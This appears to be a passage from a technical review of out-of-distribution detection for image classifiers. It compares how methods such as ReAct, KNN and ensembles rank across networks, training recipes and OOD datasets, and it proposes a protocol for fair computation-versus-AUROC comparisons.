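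The second row measures how much a method's advantage depends on the network. Suppose method A scores 0.95 on one network and 0.75 on another, and method B scores the reverse. Each method and each network then averages 0.85, so all the variation comes from how they are combined. In the real data, combinations of network and method explained three times as much variation as the choice of method alone. The share explained by these combinations rose to about a third when Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most methods do poorly.

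The effect can be large for ReAct, which caps unusually high activations in the last hidden layer. This helps separate OOD from ID images in an ordinarily trained network. The table compares ReAct with the largest logit, an even simpler score, using iNaturalist as the OOD data. MixUp trains the network on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines both with several other techniques.

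| Training recipe | FPR@95, largest logit | FPR@95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

All these networks need the same number of MACs, so changing the training recipe affects how well a method detects but not how much computation it needs. ReAct needs slightly more computation than the largest logit. With the original recipe, it also detects better, so it sits above the largest logit on the frontier. With TorchVision 2, the largest logit dominates ReAct. Krumpl and colleagues found that the newer recipes compress the features and set many more activations close to zero, which removes the pattern that ReAct relies on. They also retuned the methods for the different networks, so outdated settings are an unlikely cause of the change in ranking.

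No method was best everywhere. SCALE, which also reshapes activations, had the best average rank, but that was only 5.2 out of 21. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, had an average rank of 6.5, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than on the original network.

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects OOD inputs. The TorchVision 2 network was the most accurate, at 80.9%, but its AUROC averaged 0.743 across all methods and OOD sets. A network trained with AugMix, a milder form of augmentation, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 0.897.

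Accuracy does affect some scores directly, because AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD images. If a share a of ID images is classified correctly, then

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct ID against OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong ID against OOD)

For the top class probability, the two AUROCs averaged 0.907 and 0.677, because the network gives many of the images it misclassifies a low top class probability. The combined AUROC is 0.85 at 76% accuracy and would be 0.82 at 60%. GRAM's two AUROCs were both 0.897, so mistakes on ID images don't affect its result.

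The study included no ensembles or Bayesian methods, so it does not show whether their ranks vary as much. Ensemble members trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe would presumably all have compressed features, and averaging their predictions might not restore the information lost in compression.

A smaller test with four vision transformers agreed with the main results. The transformers were more accurate but no better at detection, and methods that reshape activations did much worse on them than on ordinary ResNets.

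### Near-OOD, far-OOD and mislabelled images

The ranking of methods can also change with the OOD data. MoDEX clearly beat a five-member ensemble on SVHN but only tied with it on CIFAR-100, whose images are more like CIFAR-10's.

Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark makes such comparisons easier by providing a fixed set of test images and common implementations. Lafage and colleagues used the OpenOOD data splits to test ensembles of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, including a deep ensemble with three members.

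| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.780 | 0.908 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.777 | 0.904 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.788 | 0.921 |
| Deep ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.780 | 0.912 |
| Packed Ensemble | 0.764 | 0.898 |
| MIMO | 0.781 | 0.891 |

MIMO matched the single network on near-OOD images but came last on far-OOD images, where the Packed Ensemble beat it. The deep ensemble was best on both, but its gains were small for three times the computation: 0.008 on near-OOD images and 0.013 on far-OOD images. Temperature scaling reduced these gains to 0.003 and 0.007. Although it is meant to improve calibration, temperature scaling can change how images rank when there are more than two classes, so it can also move a method on the frontier.

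Whether an ensemble is worth its computation also depends on how well the best single-network scores do. Lafage and colleagues did not include feature-based scores such as KNN in this test, and Krumpl and colleagues did not include ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. Across Krumpl and colleagues' networks, KNN averaged 0.879, against about 0.85 for the top class probability. That gain of nearly 0.03 takes one forward pass and a nearest-neighbor search, while Lafage and colleagues' ensemble gained about 0.01 with three passes. The networks and OOD sets differ, so this is only a hint that engineers should try a feature-based score before adding ensemble members.

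Lafage and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout only on driving scenes, where its AUROC was close to the deep ensemble's. Dropout had a slightly better FPR@95 than the deep ensemble (49.3% against 51.4%), and BatchEnsemble had the best at 48.0%.

Rankings can be unstable even on easy OOD sets. Krumpl and colleagues found that a method's AUROC often varied most between networks on the extreme and synthetic sets. They suggest that the last layer may have discarded the simple visual differences between a digit and a photograph. If so, a method that uses only that layer could do well on near-OOD images and still fail to detect handwritten digits.

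Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein examined the usual OOD sets for ImageNet in *In or Out?* (2023) and found that in some of them more than half of the images showed an ImageNet class, which makes those images ID. They built a replacement, NINCO, and checked every image in it for ImageNet classes.

If a share c of the supposed OOD images are ordinary ID images, a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

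(1 − c)A + 0.5c

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.86 if 20% of the OOD set were mislabelled ID images, and a perfect detector could score no more than 0.75 if half were. This would shrink the differences between methods without changing their order. The order can change if the mislabelled images are unusual. Suppose method A has an AUROC of 0.95 on the true OOD images and 0.40 on the mislabelled ones, because it assigns them low uncertainty, while method B has 0.93 and 0.60. With 20% mislabelled, B scores 0.864 and A scores 0.84, even though A is the better detector.

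Pretraining creates a related problem. Lafage and colleagues pretrained their networks on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that the images in SSB-hard, a standard near-OOD test set, come from. Those networks may have learned to recognise objects that are meant to be unfamiliar in the test. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this by using only networks trained on the ordinary 1,000-class ImageNet.

### Is the exact posterior uncertain on OOD inputs?

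More computation often brings an approximation closer to the exact Bayesian posterior, but this helps detection only if the exact posterior's predictions are uncertain on OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that they need not be.

They begin with a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which give different outputs for every input. If the data come from g, enough training examples rule out h, so no epistemic uncertainty remains for any input, however unfamiliar. Epistemic uncertainty can reveal OOD inputs only if the functions that fit the data agree on ID inputs and disagree elsewhere. Whether they do depends on the prior over functions, which comes from the architecture and the prior over weights.

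Real networks can represent far more than two functions, but exact inference on them is normally impossible. D'Angelo and Henning therefore study infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes under suitable priors. In regression, the variance of such a process can be computed exactly. Like GAPA's variance, it equals the prior variance minus a reduction due to the training points.

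With a distance-based kernel like GAPA's, that reduction fades far from the data, so the variance is high there. The kernel of a ReLU network instead depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them.

A ReLU network without bias terms can have zero epistemic variance far from its training data. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so f(10x) = 10f(x). If noise-free training data fix the output at x, they also fix it at 10x, however far 10x is from the training inputs. When the input is all zeros, the output is always zero. In a classifier, every plausible network would then give all the classes equal probability, so predictive entropy would be at its maximum and mutual information would be zero.

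D'Angelo and Henning fitted several such Gaussian processes to inputs from two clusters. For common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the inputs. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave similar results, so infinite width does not seem to be the cause. A network with cosine activations has a kernel closer to the distance-based one, so the choice of architecture matters.

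They also argue that good generalisation can conflict with OOD detection. Suppose a quantity repeats every 24 hours and the prior includes this pattern. A model trained on Monday's data can be rightly confident in its predictions for Tuesday, so its uncertainty doesn't show that Tuesday's inputs lie outside the training range.

The argument may help explain why Sampled Laplace, the slowest method in Bergna and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, had an average gain of only 0.010. GAPA's larger gain is also consistent with it, since GAPA's kernel measures distance from stored activations. But SNGP's kernel is distance-based too, and its average gain was 0.003, so a distance-based kernel is not enough by itself to produce a large gain.

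### Do epistemic scores help anyway?

In practice, epistemic scores may still often detect OOD inputs well, whatever the theory guarantees. Bergna and colleagues' tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST provide some support for this. Twelve of their methods produce a distribution over predictions, which gives 24 comparisons between mutual information and predictive entropy. Mutual information had a higher AUROC in 17, the same AUROC in two and a lower one in five. With Fashion-MNIST as ID data, using mutual information instead of predictive entropy raised the deep ensemble's AUROC by 0.075 and Monte Carlo dropout's by 0.061.

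In the same test, using mutual information caused some large losses, lowering the results for last-layer Laplace by 0.134 and for ELLA by 0.081. In tests on harder images by Christensen and colleagues and by Gillis, Xu and colleagues, mutual information often did no better than scores that ignore disagreement.

These results are consistent with D'Angelo and Henning, who argue only that good detection isn't guaranteed. An ensemble's disagreement also differs from the uncertainty of an exact posterior because it depends partly on how the members were trained. If a system already produces several predictions, mutual information takes almost no extra computation and is worth testing. But its record is too uneven to justify the extra computation of producing several predictions without first testing them on the network in question.

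### A protocol for a fair frontier

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compares its classifier with ten uncertainty methods, but it changes the network along with the method. The ten methods mostly use a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, while the *VOLTA* classifier uses features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so any advantage may come from the features. The ResNet-18 also needs about 1.8 billion MACs per image, compared with roughly 0.1 billion for the small network. Ray and Srivastava save the features to disk for reuse, and a timing that started from the saved features would miss most of this computation.

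A fairer comparison could work as follows:

1. Use at least three backbones, including two with the same architecture but different training recipes and one with a different architecture. For ImageNet, these could be a ResNet-50 with the original recipe, one with TorchVision 2 and a ViT-B/16. Attach every post-hoc method to the same trained networks, and report its gain over the plain network as well as its AUROC.

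2. Test on at least two near-OOD sets, two far-OOD sets and one simple synthetic set. Ray and Srivastava warn that a single pair such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN can give a biased picture. Check the sets for ID images, state what data the network saw in pretraining, and report each set separately.

3. Include baselines that need little computation: the top class probability, the largest logit, a Mahalanobis distance and KNN. Add a two-member ensemble and a larger single network, since an engineer could spend the extra computation on either.

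4. For methods that produce several predictions, report both predictive entropy and mutual information. Choose settings on ID data where possible. If a method needs OOD data for tuning, use different OOD sets from those in the test, and give every method the same data.

5. Retrain each backbone with at least five seeds. If retraining changes AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between two independently trained methods has a standard error of 0.0032 with five seeds, so a gap of 0.007 is only just distinguishable from chance. Comparing post-hoc methods on the same networks cancels some of this variation. For ensembles, train a larger pool and draw members from it at random, as Jordahn and colleagues did.

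6. Report two measures of inference cost: MACs per input, and measured time on named hardware with a stated batch size. If the system must respond to single inputs, measure latency at batch size 1. List peak memory, stored data and fitting time beside the plot.

7. Tune the implementations to a similar standard. Run ensemble members or samples together where the hardware allows it, use the same numerical precision throughout, and exclude start-up time. Plot several settings of any method with a dial, such as the number of dropout passes.

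8. Draw a separate frontier for each combination of backbone and OOD set, and repeat it for each seed. Report how often each method is on the frontier, and how far its AUROC falls below the best available for the same computation. Three backbones and five OOD sets give 15 combinations. A method on the frontier in 13 of them is a safer choice than one that has the highest AUROC in four and falls below the plain network in the rest.
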